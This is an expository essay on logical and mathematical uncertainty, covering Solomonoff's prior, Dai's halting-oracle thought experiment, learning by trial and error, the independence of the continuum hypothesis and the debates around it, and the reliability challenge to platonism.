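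λ(b) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> over the shortest-form programs p whose output starts with b.

Here "shortest-form" means that no shorter initial part of p produces b. The weight is roughly the chance that the machine produces b when fed coin flips as its program. If some 20-bit program prints endless zeros, a string of a million zeros has a weight of at least 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. Generating the digits themselves by coin flips would produce that string with a probability of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. After seeing b, the probability that the next digit is 1 is λ(b1)/λ(b), where b1 is b followed by a 1.

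Every hypothesis in this mixture is a program. No program answers every halting question correctly, so the mixture doesn't include the hypothesis that the box always answers correctly.

Dai considered replacing the programs with ones that can consult a halting oracle, but the same problem recurs because these stronger programs can't solve their own halting problem. Dai had also proposed weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in set theory, but such a prior gives zero probability to a device that correctly answers every question in the language of set theory. In a 2009 discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai gave a general argument against any universal prior. For any well-defined prior and any tiny threshold that has a short name, "the first object to which this prior gives a probability below this threshold" is a short description of an object.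 A prior that favours everything with a short description should therefore have given that object a much higher probability.

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print what. A halting oracle would let one calculate the prior to any desired accuracy, so the AI in Dai's story would need one of the aliens' boxes to work out its own credences. The prior's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Neth describes machines on which "ten zeros and then ones" is a simpler pattern than endless zeros. The standard reply is that this choice is harmless because all versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate. But Neth shows that their computable approximations, the only versions people or machines could actually use, need not agree.

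### Matching every computable predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior is meant to predict at least as well, in the long run, as any computable method, including one that reasons about uncomputable things. It does not assume that the universe is computable. If people's thinking is computable, the mixture already includes their way of predicting the box.

This reply rests on a simple bound. If a computable predictor gives the observed data a probability of q and has a weight of w in the mixture, the mixture gives the data a probability of at least w × q. With a w of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the mixture can never fall more than 100 bits behind the predictor in logarithmic score, however long the data and whatever produced them. The mixture falls behind by about one bit on a question where it gives 50% to the right answer and the predictor gives 99%. After offsetting any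 questions where the mixture does better, this can happen only about 100 times, or for about four days at one query an hour. For a program encoding a whole human mind, the weight would be so much smaller that the bound would guarantee almost nothing in any realistic test. But the rule "expect later checks to agree with the box" is short, so its weight is much larger.

Dai answered with the example of a being that has a hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer. The being computes which next digit the prior assigns the higher probability and always produces the other one. Guessing the digit with the higher probability is then always wrong, while always guessing 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky expected the prior's probabilities to approach 50% here, which would limit its loss in logarithmic score. Both points can be right, because the guarantee concerns probabilities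 and not the number of correct guesses.

In another of Dai's examples, someone gives the next digit a probability of 1/BB(100) of being 0, where BB(n) is the nth busy beaver number. A bet that pays BB(101) if the digit is 0 is worth taking, because BB(101) is vastly larger than BB(100). The person can see this without being able to calculate either number. The guarantee doesn't cover predictors that express credences this way, because nobody can compute the credences.

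A variant of the thought experiment uses a sheet of paper instead of a box. The aliens say that it lists the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program made of coin flips halts. The first n digits of omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the number given by these digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above omega.

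Someone might initially give the sheet a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine and assume that its digits are random if it is not. If mathematicians then verify the first 30 digits, the odds that the sheet is genuine rise by a factor of about a billion, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favor. This person will then be very confident that the 31st digit is also correct.

Someone using Solomonoff's prior can learn this too, provided the data include the sheet. If the data begin with the thousand digits on the sheet, followed by the result of each check, then a short program can produce the results by copying the digits. Someone using the prior would therefore soon expect the next check to agree, as an ordinary person would. Without the sheet, they would keep giving the next digit about 50%, because the digits of omega are as hard to compress as coin flips.

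A person who trusts the sheet also believes that the digits nobody will ever check, such as the 900th, are correct. The prior assigns probabilities only to data, and no data will ever show whether those digits are correct. Some programs in the mixture may contain reasoning about omega and use it to make predictions. But if one program treats the unchecked digits as genuine, another treats them as invented, and both make the same predictions, their relative weights depend only on their lengths on the chosen universal machine, and the data never change them. So Yudkowsky's reply works for everything that people will observe, but it doesn't support a belief about the unchecked digits.

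### What trial and error can settle

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied which questions a program can settle if it is allowed to change its answer. Such a program succeeds if, after finitely many changes, it stays with the right answer forever. It does not have to indicate when it has made its last change.

A program can solve the halting problem in this weaker sense. It answers "never halts" while it runs the given program and changes its answer if that program halts. A program can treat every universal claim the same way, by accepting the claim and searching for a counterexample. The common practice of trusting ZFC unless somebody derives a contradiction therefore follows a method that is eventually right about every universal claim.

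No program can get all Pi-2 claims right by trial and error. One kind of Pi-2 claim is "this program prints infinitely many 1s", which means that after every step there is a later step at which it prints a 1. If a learner could get all such claims right, we could write a program that runs the learner on the program's own code and prints a 1 whenever the learner's latest answer is "finitely many". If the learner settles on "finitely many", the program prints infinitely many 1s, and if it settles on "infinitely many", the program stops printing 1s, so the learner is wrong either way. A learner could still be right about any single claim, such as the twin prime conjecture, because either always answering "true" or always answering "false" must be right.

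Being right eventually is also a weak guarantee. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* compares it with statistics, where researchers often rely on theorems about unlimited data, which is reasonable because they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Trial and error has no such rate. Someone who accepted that π(x) is always smaller than li(x) until a search found an exception would still accept it today, although it is false.

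### When observations determine the answer

Bayesian reasoners seem to have a stronger guarantee. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that, under fairly weak assumptions, they are certain that their credences will converge to the truth as they observe more events. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a general theorem of this kind in 1982 for languages that contain arithmetic and predicates for empirical facts. Their theorem requires that the observations together determine the answer.

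Suppose that someone inspects an endless numbered row of swans. Let p be the prior probability that they are all white, and let q<sub>n</sub> be the prior probability that the first n are white. After seeing n white swans and no others, the credence that all are white is

p / q<sub>n</sub>.

Gaifman and Snir's framework requires q<sub>n</sub> to approach p as n grows, which logicians call Gaifman's condition. This makes sense if the numbered swans are all the swans there are. Under this condition, the credence rises to 1 unless p is zero. If p is zero, the credence stays at zero even if every swan is white, but the reasoner was certain beforehand that not every swan would be white. Dai's AI can likewise be certain that it will converge to the truth because it has already ruled out a real halting oracle.

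The logical inductor's limiting credences don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. In the earlier example, the inductor ends up certain, for each length, that no contradiction has that length, so q<sub>n</sub> is 1 for every n, while p is 0.9. Its credence in consistency therefore stays at 90%, however many lengths anyone checks. Even checking every ordinary number would not determine the answer in a model that also has nonstandard numbers.

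Requiring Gaifman's condition for arithmetic would remove this doubt, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that no program could then produce the credences. A reasoner who is certain of the theorems of Peano arithmetic, obeys the laws of probability and satisfies the condition would be certain of every arithmetical truth. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, every instance is a theorem, so any finite number of instances together have a probability of 1 and, by the condition, so does the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, its counterexample gives it a probability of 0. The same argument then applies to Pi-2 claims and, step by step, to every sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no program can find these credences, even by trial and error.

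Gaifman and Snir assume that their reasoners know every truth of arithmetic from the start, and require only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable. The consistency of ZFC is a statement of arithmetic, so their theorem doesn't apply to anyone who is unsure whether ZFC is consistent.

Without Gaifman's condition, a program can reach coherent credences by trial and error. One method goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. But no program can calculate coherent credences outright, or even give lower bounds that rise towards them. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because its credences become coherent only in the limit. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a standard no computable reasoner can meet cannot be a norm for real reasoners. If so, nobody is irrational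 merely for failing to be certain of every arithmetical truth.

### The cost of certainty about universal claims

A more modest aim would be a program that revises its credences each day and eventually becomes certain of every true universal claim. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that if such a program also meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short, true Pi-2 claims, as MIRI's *New report* explains.

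A self-referential sentence like Gödel's is enough to show why. Suppose that a program calculates the reasoner's credences for each day, that they converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. Gödel's method gives us a sentence φ that is true if and only if

for every day n, there is a later day on which the credence in φ is below 1%.

This is a Pi-2 claim, because we can check any particular day by running the program. Suppose that φ is false. Then there is some day N after which the credence in φ never falls below 1%. This is a true universal claim about the days after N, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. But it implies that φ is false, so the credence in φ must approach zero and eventually fall below 1%, which is a contradiction.

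So φ is true, and the reasoner's credence in φ falls below 1% infinitely often. Since the credence converges, its limit is at most 1%. Replacing the 1% in φ with any smaller positive number, such as one in a million, gives a true sentence that the reasoner considers even less likely.

The same problem arises if the reasoner ends up at least 99.5% confident, rather than certain, of every true universal claim. If φ were false, the reasoner's credence in φ would then have to fall to 0.5% or less, which contradicts its staying at 1% or more.

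Logical inductors don't become certain of every true universal claim, so the theorem does not apply to them. For example, φ might be false and have a limiting price of 2 cents, which is a small error. The inductor would then assign a probability of at most 98% to the true universal claim that the price of φ stays at or above 1 cent from a certain day on.

The sentence φ is about the reasoner's own credences, and the theorem gives no particular reason to expect similar trouble with the twin prime conjecture. It also doesn't count against someone who is 99.99% sure that ZFC is consistent, since that is only one universal claim. But a computable reasoner that was as confident of every true universal claim would have to be almost certain that some true Pi-2 claims are false.

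## The continuum hypothesis: is there a fact to be right about?

The continuum hypothesis is about infinite sets of numbers, unlike the consistency of ZFC, and set theorists disagree about whether it has a truth value. If it has none, no degree of confidence in it can be accurate.

### Sizes of infinity

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with nothing left over. Pairing each whole number n with 2n shows that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers look like only half of them. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a continuous line) than whole numbers, so infinite sets can differ in size.

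The best-known proof uses endless sequences of 0s and 1s, which are as numerous as the real numbers. Given any numbered list of these sequences, we can construct a new one whose first digit differs from that of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from that of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no numbered list can contain them all.

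The size of the set of whole numbers is ℵ<sub>0</sub> (aleph-zero). The next sizes are ℵ<sub>1</sub>, ℵ<sub>2</sub> and so on, with no size between one and the next. Mathematicians call the set of real numbers the continuum. The continuum hypothesis, which Cantor proposed in 1878, is that the continuum has size ℵ<sub>1</sub>. In other words, every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the whole continuum. David Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900.

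### Gödel's small universe and Cohen's larger one

Mathematicians show that axioms leave a claim open by describing one structure where the axioms and the claim are true and another where the axioms are true but the claim is false. *From geometry to geology* (Reitz, 2016) gives the example of Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that through a point off a given line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Euclid's first four postulates hold both on a flat plane and inside a disc where "lines" are the arcs that meet the disc's edge at right angles. The parallel postulate is true on the plane but false in the disc, because many such arcs can pass through one point without meeting a given arc.

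Gödel's structure, which he published in full in 1940, is the constructible universe, or L. It grows in stages, and each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC are true in L, and that the continuum hypothesis, which says there are exactly ℵ<sub>1</sub> real numbers, is true there too. So nobody can disprove the hypothesis from ZFC unless ZFC is inconsistent.

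In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove it either, by adding real numbers to a universe of sets. He started with a universe that looks countable from outside, meaning that an outsider could list all its sets, although the list itself is not one of them. He then added ℵ<sub>2</sub> new real numbers, as the universe itself measures size, building them from finite pieces of information that each fix a few digits of a few of the numbers. Because the universe is countable from outside, an outsider can also list every requirement that can be stated inside it, such as that two particular new numbers differ somewhere, and choose digits to meet each in turn. This leaves the new numbers so free of special patterns that adding them, along with every set one can construct from them, breaks none of the axioms. The technique is called forcing because each fact about the enlarged universe is forced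 to be true by some finite piece of information.

Cohen produced a set of intermediate size by enlarging the continuum, so that the ℵ<sub>1</sub> real numbers that were there before became that set. Aaronson (2020), in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, admits to having long imagined that Cohen added a new set of intermediate size instead. With forcing, set theorists can make the size of the continuum ℵ<sub>1</sub>, ℵ<sub>2</sub>, ℵ<sub>155</sub> or almost any other aleph.

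The continuum hypothesis and the consistency of ZFC are independent of ZFC in different ways. The claim that ZFC is consistent is false only in models with nonstandard numbers, while the continuum hypothesis and its negation each hold in some models whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones. Aaronson describes both the models where the hypothesis holds and those where it fails as at least somewhat plausible sketches of mathematical reality, and both have defenders.

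### Gödel's hope for new axioms

Platonism is the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us and that mathematical sentences are true or false of them. Gödel was a platonist, and thought that the independence of the continuum hypothesis showed only that the ZFC axioms were incomplete. *A Structural Analysis of Infinity in Set Theory and Modern Algebra* (2025) quotes him as saying that a proof of undecidability could satisfy only people who deny that the axioms have a well-defined meaning. In 1947 he predicted that the problem would lead to new axioms that would make it possible to disprove the continuum hypothesis. For at least part of his life, he thought that the size of the continuum was ℵ<sub>2</sub>.

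Mathematicians support new axioms in two ways. Intrinsic support comes from the concept of set. The axiom of choice, for example, lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many nonempty sets at once, and many people find this obvious once they understand what a set is. Extrinsic support comes from an axiom's consequences, such as how many questions it settles and how well the answers fit together. Cevik (2023), in *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets*, points out that two axioms can both have intrinsic support and still contradict each other. The axiom of choice contradicts the axiom of determinacy, which says that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind, and both have some intuitive appeal. Cevik would choose between such axioms by their extrinsic merits.

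Gödel's main candidates were large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that nobody can prove from ZFC that they exist. These axioms turned out to be very fruitful. They imply, for instance, that the axiom of determinacy holds for games whose rules one can define in terms of real numbers, which settles most classical questions about definable sets of real numbers. *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025) cites the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin's view that the truth of such axioms became evident only after much work.

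But large cardinal axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing can make the hypothesis true or false by changing only sets far smaller than the large cardinals, which survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* calls this ironic, because large cardinal axioms effectively settle every question simpler than the continuum hypothesis, which Gödel chose as his test case.

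According to other candidate axioms, the universe of sets is as rich as possible. Roughly, if forcing could add an object of a certain kind without doing too much damage, a good enough approximation to it already exists. The strongest axiom of this type, Martin's Maximum<sup>++</sup>, implies that the continuum has size ℵ<sub>2</sub>. So does Woodin's axiom (∗), or "star". For decades nobody knew whether the two axioms were compatible. Asperó and Schindler (2019; final version 2021) proved in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (*)* that the first implies the second.

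This is probably the best argument that the continuum hypothesis is false. Two axioms that looked like rivals turn out to be connected, and both imply that the continuum has the size Gödel guessed. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the axioms were independently motivated. Menachem Magidor, who helped develop Martin's Maximum, described both as expressing the idea that the universe of sets is rich. Someone who doesn't share this idea has no reason to be impressed that two axioms expressing it agree.

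### Woodin's arguments on both sides

Around 2000, Woodin argued that the hypothesis is false. Given enough large cardinals, forcing cannot change the answer to any question about the real numbers and their definable sets. Woodin wanted the same stability for questions about sets built from at most ℵ<sub>1</sub> members, because the continuum hypothesis is one of those questions. Assuming large cardinals and an unproved statement called the Strong Ω Conjecture, Woodin proved that some axioms provide this stability and that every such axiom implies the continuum hypothesis is false. One of these axioms, (∗), stands out because it makes true as many claims of a certain form as possible.

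The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a parallel argument for the hypothesis. Woodin proved in 1985 that, if there are enough large cardinals, the continuum hypothesis stabilises claims of the form "there is a set of real numbers such that …", where the rest of the claim mentions only real numbers. If a further conjecture is true, some axioms of the right form also provide stability at the next level of complexity, and all of them imply the continuum hypothesis. The encyclopedia describes this as the weaker case, partly because there is some evidence against the conjecture. Peter Koellner and Woodin also proved that if a stable theory exists for a large enough part of the universe, there is another that gives the opposite answer about the continuum hypothesis, so stability alone can't decide between them.

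Since about 2010 Woodin has worked on a different programme, which favours the hypothesis. In Gödel's L, the continuum hypothesis is true and almost every natural question has an answer, but L is too small to contain the larger large cardinals. Woodin is looking for an "ultimate" version of L that would be equally orderly and contain them all. If the programme succeeds, the axiom that every set belongs to this version of L would imply the continuum hypothesis. According to the encyclopedia, rival axioms have the same advantages, and at least one of them would imply that the hypothesis is false.

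Woodin's earlier theorems remain valid. Both cases depend on conjectures and on the premise that the true universe of sets is the one with the most attractive structure. A platonist needs some reason to expect this, because platonism alone doesn't imply that the sets are orderly.

### Hamkins and the many universes

Pluralism, or the multiverse view, is the position that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) combines it with a kind of platonism, on which all these universes really exist. Set theorists can use forcing to go from one universe to another where the hypothesis is true, or to one where it is false, and they know in great detail how to do this while keeping other features fixed. Hamkins argues that this knowledge settles the continuum hypothesis,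 so it is a mistake to call the question open.

Hamkins also argues that nobody will ever settle the continuum hypothesis in the way Gödel hoped, by deriving it or its negation from an obviously true principle. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis holds and in universes where it fails, so if someone shows that a principle rules out either kind, they will stop regarding the principle as obvious.

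Chris Freiling's "axiom of symmetry" of 1986 is the main example. Suppose a function f assigns to each real number x a countable set f(x), meaning a set no larger than the set of whole numbers. Two darts thrown at the real line land at x and y. A countable set is a negligible part of the line, so the second dart almost certainly misses f(x). The order of the throws shouldn't matter, so the first dart almost certainly misses f(y) as well. Freiling's axiom claims only that, for any f, there is at least one pair x and y where y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y).

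Suppose a function f assigns each real number x a countable set of real numbers, f(x), and we throw two darts at random at the real number line. Freiling claimed that, whatever f is, the darts can land on two numbers that are not in each other's sets. If the continuum hypothesis is true, this claim is false, because we could then arrange the real numbers in an order in which each has only countably many others before it. Let f(x) contain x and everything before it. Of any two numbers, one comes before the other, so one dart always lands in the other's set. Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false, but most mathematicians were not persuaded. They replied that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that certain sets have a well-defined area, although some sets don't.

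Hamkins's prediction about how set theorists will react seems right, but the reaction alone doesn't show that there are many universes. Koellner, whom Cevik cites, denies that set theorists ever dreamed of settling the hypothesis with an obvious principle. A platonist like Gödel can also accept all the results about models proved by forcing and still hold that only one universe contains all the sets. Similarly, a geometer can work in a non-Euclidean disc without believing that physical space is curved. Hamkins replies that believers in a single universe then have to explain why their experience of the others is so convincing if those universes are imaginary.

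Pluralists have their own difficulty in deciding which universes to admit. If every consistent theory describes a legitimate universe, and ZFC is consistent, then some legitimate universes contain a "proof" that ZFC is inconsistent. Pluralists have to assume that ZFC is consistent to show that these universes exist, but then have to say that this assumption is true in some universes and false in others. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (Ternullo, 2023) mentions Justin Clarke-Doane's proposal to admit only theories with no false consequences about whole numbers.

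A more cautious pluralist can start from one universe with large cardinals and admit only the universes that forcing connects to it. In this multiverse, each question about whole numbers has a single answer, but the question of whether the continuum hypothesis is true does not. Woodin objected that, if certain conjectures are true, we could in principle calculate a broad class of truths about this whole multiverse from the truths about a fairly small part of each universe. That conflicts with a common idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any such part to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers four replies and concludes that pluralists probably need to modify the view.

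### Doubts about the question itself

Solomon Feferman (1997), in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, called the continuum hypothesis "inherently vague" and described this belief as a gut feeling based on history and philosophy. His historical reasons were the long failure to settle the hypothesis and Levy and Solovay's result, which rules out a great many possible solutions. His philosophical reason concerned the idea of an arbitrary set, since the hypothesis is about all sets of real numbers, including those that no rule describes. He held that this idea is not definite enough to give the question an answer, and that anyone who made it precise, for instance by allowing only definable sets, would be asking a different question.

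Rathjen (2014), in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*, made part of this view mathematical by proving a conjecture of Feferman's. In ordinary logic, every sentence is either true or false (the law of excluded middle). Feferman proposed a set theory that applies this law only to sentences about completed collections. It treats the real numbers as a completed collection, but not the sets of real numbers. Rathjen proved that "the continuum hypothesis is either true or false" is not a theorem of this theory. That sentence would follow at once if the theory also treated all the sets of real numbers as a completed collection, so the result will persuade only people who already share Feferman's doubt about arbitrary sets.

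An argument for the opposite view has the same weakness. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1930 that if we read the axioms of set theory as referring to literally all the subsets of each set, then the continuum hypothesis is either true in every structure that satisfies them or false in every one. But this argument relies on the phrase "literally all the subsets", which Feferman found indefinite.

Levy argues that a pluralist who doubts that the continuum hypothesis has an answer can't also be sure that ZFC is consistent. We can think of a set of real numbers as the result of infinitely many independent choices, one for each real number, about whether to include it. Someone who finds this idea clear should think that the hypothesis is either true or false. Someone who doesn't, Levy argues, has no good reason to believe that third-order arithmetic is consistent. (This is a theory of whole numbers, sets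 of whole numbers and sets of those sets, and it is much weaker than ZFC.) The argument works against anyone who agrees with Levy that only proof and intuition can justify belief, but not against a pluralist who trusts ZFC because nobody has found a contradiction in it.

Formalists go further than Feferman, who accepted that the whole numbers are definite. *Formalism 25* (Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) defends the logician Abraham Robinson's version of formalism. Robinson held that the phrase "infinite totality" refers to nothing, physical or platonic. On this view, there is no intended universe of sets for the continuum hypothesis to be true of, and no completed collection of whole numbers to guarantee that the twin prime conjecture is true or false. Robinson still thought that mathematicians should carry on as if infinite totalities existed, so his formalism leaves them free to prove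 the same theorems but restricts what they may claim about them.

Some mathematicians would rather change the axioms than argue about the question. *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026) proposes axioms that contradict the axiom of choice, include Freiling's principle and have models as definite as the continuum. Giving up choice also splits the continuum hypothesis into several claims. Given enough large cardinals, for example, there is a universe without choice where no set of real numbers has an intermediate size, so the hypothesis is true there in Cantor's first wording. But the wording that says the real numbers have size ℵ<sub>1</sub> is false there, because they cannot be put in the kind of order that size requires.

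### No consequences for arithmetic

Large cardinal axioms have consequences for whole numbers that don't follow from ZFC alone. Even the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, one of the smaller kinds, implies that ZFC is consistent, and hence that the 215-state machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC never halts. A finite calculation could therefore refute such an axiom. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom, and by 1971 Kenneth Kunen had derived a contradiction from it and ZFC. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) classifies the sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves open by what it takes to prove them. Most of the known concrete examples are provable in ZFC or a weaker theory, and others require large cardinal axioms.

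The continuum hypothesis has no such consequences, and neither does its negation. Suppose that someone proves a sentence P about whole numbers from ZFC and the continuum hypothesis. Forcing can extend any model of ZFC to one where the hypothesis is true, and P must be true there because it follows from the axioms. But forcing adds no whole numbers and changes no sums or products, so P, which mentions only whole numbers, must be true in the original model too. P is therefore true in every model of ZFC, and so, by another theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, it has a proof in ZFC alone.

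The same argument works for the negation of the continuum hypothesis, because forcing can also make the hypothesis false. Lubarsky (2015), in *question*, gives an even shorter argument for the case of the hypothesis itself. Every model of set theory contains its own version of L, which has the same whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis and the axiom of choice are true there, so neither is needed to prove P. Kennedy (2008), in *Follow-up to Eliminability of AC*, traces the observation to Georg Kreisel. Kleinberg (1981), in *An Absoluteness Theorem*, gives the example that anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis using the continuum hypothesis could have proved it without.

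Joseph Shoenfield extended the result from whole numbers to fairly simple statements about real numbers. As *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) explains, his theorem suggests that ZFC has the same consequences of this kind whether we add the hypothesis, its negation or neither. For more complex statements, there is a small difference. The hypothesis still adds nothing, however many times a statement quantifies over real numbers, according to *Set-theoretic absoluteness for analysts and separable C*-algebras without Choice* (2026). But its negation implies that there are more than ℵ<sub>1</sub> real numbers, and L never contains more than ℵ<sub>1</sub> of them, so some real number must lie outside L. ZFC alone cannot prove this if ZFC is consistent. No calculation could check it, though, and large cardinal axioms also imply it.

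Arithmetical results that we can check can still count against an axiom that implies something about the continuum. Martin's Maximum<sup>++</sup> implies that theories asserting the existence of some quite large cardinals are consistent, so a contradiction in one of them would refute it. But this wouldn't make the continuum hypothesis more likely to be true, except for someone who rejected it because of Martin's Maximum<sup>++</sup>. Forcing can extend any universe where that axiom holds to one where the continuum hypothesis is true and all the arithmetic is the same. Every theory that implies the hypothesis is false has a rival that implies it is true and has the same arithmetical consequences.

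Two mathematicians could therefore agree about every sentence of arithmetic, including which programs halt, and still disagree about the continuum hypothesis. Even if both had answered every arithmetical question correctly, their records would not show which of them to trust about the hypothesis, just as payouts could not distinguish between the two traders who disagreed about an independent sentence.

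### Simplicity, fruitfulness and expert opinion

The continuum hypothesis is simple in that it makes the continuum as small as Cantor's theorem allows. Its generalisation to all infinite sets also gives a complete rule for calculating powers of infinite sizes. But the claim that every set belongs to L is simple in the same way, and most set theorists reject it because they see no reason the universe should be so small. Whether people lean towards the continuum hypothesis or against it will depend on whether they prefer the smallest universe or the richest, and neither preference has been tested on similar questions with known answers.

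Fruitfulness is also hard to use as evidence. A union of countably many sets of real numbers with total length zero also has length zero, and one can ask how many such sets it takes to get a union that doesn't. Set theorists have defined many infinite sizes like this one, which can differ in intricate ways. If the continuum hypothesis is true, they are all ℵ<sub>1</sub> and the subject becomes trivial. *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* mentions that one could take the rich structure of these sizes as evidence against the hypothesis. A formalist or a pluralist can choose axioms because they are interesting, but a platonist has to explain why interesting axioms are more likely to be true.

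Extrinsic support for an axiom is more convincing when it includes consequences that could have turned out to be false. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that one player has a winning strategy in every game in a broad class of infinite games. In 1975 he proved the same for a large part of that class from ZFC alone. A counterexample among those games would have counted heavily against the axiom. Neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation can have false arithmetical consequences unless ZFC does too, so neither gains support from passing such a test in arithmetic.

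The closest thing to checked cases are the sets of real numbers that someone can define. Cantor and Ivar Bendixson proved that no closed set (one that contains all its limit points) has an intermediate size. Mikhail Suslin extended this to a much larger class, and assuming large cardinals, it holds for every set in a very broad hierarchy of definable sets. But Martin doubted that this supports the hypothesis. The proofs show that every uncountable set in these classes contains a particularly regular copy of the whole continuum, and the axiom of choice implies that some other uncountable sets don't. So the checked cases are unrepresentative, like the operators for which mathematicians could prove that an invariant subspace exists.

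That leaves expert opinion, which depends heavily on training. For example, Hamkins reports that many mathematicians outside set theory find it obvious that a larger set always has more subsets, and some have asked online how to prove it. Almost all set theorists reject this principle as an axiom, knowing that it fails in Cohen's original model and that Martin's Maximum contradicts it. Perhaps their experience has corrected a naive intuition, or perhaps they have merely grown used to universes where the principle fails. Reitz observes that a typical set theorist may believe in a single universe but works every day as if there were many, and that this work nudges set theorists towards pluralism.

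Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, imagines a history in which the founders of calculus developed a rigorous theory of infinitely small numbers, and their successors regarded the enlarged number line as a standard structure, like the real numbers. Mathematicians would then have wanted to prove that there is only one such structure. They could prove this with the continuum hypothesis, under natural conditions, but without it there might be several. Hamkins argues that they would therefore have come to see the hypothesis as a basic axiom, indispensable even for calculus.

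If this is right, equally able mathematicians could have become confident of the continuum hypothesis because of the order in which they happened to discover things. On Hamkins's view this is not a problem, since different histories would lead people to prefer different universes. But it is a serious problem for a platonist who relies on what seems natural to experts, because experts with that history would find the hypothesis natural even if it were false. The next section discusses whether any account of mathematical intuition can avoid this problem.

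### What a credence of 80% would mean

Suppose someone's credence in the continuum hypothesis is 80%. A platonist can take this literally: there is one universe of sets, the hypothesis is either true or false there, and the person thinks it four times as likely to be true as false. An ideal reasoner who knew all the facts would have a credence of 100% or 0%. Nobody can check the 80% against the truth, but the same is true of a credence about Cleopatra's grapes, which still makes sense.

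For a pluralist like Hamkins, "the continuum hypothesis is true" is incomplete until somebody says which universe they mean. Ternullo suggests that a pluralist can keep definite truth by making it relative to a particular structure. A credence of 80% then makes sense if the person has a specific universe in mind and is unsure whether the hypothesis holds there. The 80% can't mean that the hypothesis is true in 80% of all universes, because every universe where it is true has an extension where it is false, and vice versa, and nobody has found a natural way to count them. One could assign weights to the universes, as the prices of a logical inductor do to models, but the 80% would then describe the chosen weights. Cevik, who ranks universes by plausibility, could also read it as a comparison between the plausibility of universes where the hypothesis is true and that of universes where it is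 false.

On Feferman's view, the 80% is a mistake if it means confidence in a definite fact. Someone who shares this view might give 10% to the hypothesis, 10% to its negation and 80% to there being no answer. A formalist can reinterpret the credence as a prediction, for instance that by 2100 most set theorists will have adopted an axiom that implies the hypothesis. This prediction can be checked, and someone could be well calibrated on many like it. But a platonist would say that this is a different question, because set theorists might adopt a false axiom.

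Most people are probably unsure which of these positions is right, so a single number can be misleading. Suppose someone is 60% confident that there is a fact about the continuum hypothesis, and 80% confident that the hypothesis is true if there is one. Their credence that it is true is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, their credence that it is false is 12%, and their credence that it is neither is 40%. This person could honestly report that they are 80% confident in the hypothesis, or that it is less likely than not to be true.

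## How beliefs about sets or morals could match the facts

In Hamkins's imagined history, mathematicians would find the continuum hypothesis natural even if it were false. A platonist who trusts mathematicians' intuitions about axioms needs some reason to think that real mathematicians' intuitions are more reliable. Philosophers call this the reliability challenge, the demand to explain how such beliefs could match the facts, and they also put it to people who believe in objective moral facts.

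### Benacerraf and Field

Paul Benacerraf raised the problem in 1973. He favoured a causal theory of knowledge, on which someone knows that there is a cup on the table only if the cup has affected them, for example by reflecting light into their eyes. Numbers and sets, as platonists think of them, have no effects on anything, so on this theory it is hard to see how anyone could know about them.

In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, Clarke-Doane (2016) explains why this version is no longer very persuasive. The causal theory has trouble explaining knowledge of general truths and of events far away in space and time. Alvin Goldman, who invented it, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later gave it up.

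Hartry Field's version of the problem needs no theory of knowledge. He grants that mathematical objects exist, that the standard theories are true of them, and that people have some reason to believe those theories. He asks why mathematicians' beliefs agree so well with the facts about objects that never affect them. He compares this to someone claiming to be right about nearly everything that happens each day in a remote village in Nepal, with nothing to explain the success. He argues that if explaining the agreement seems impossible even in principle, that undermines the beliefs.

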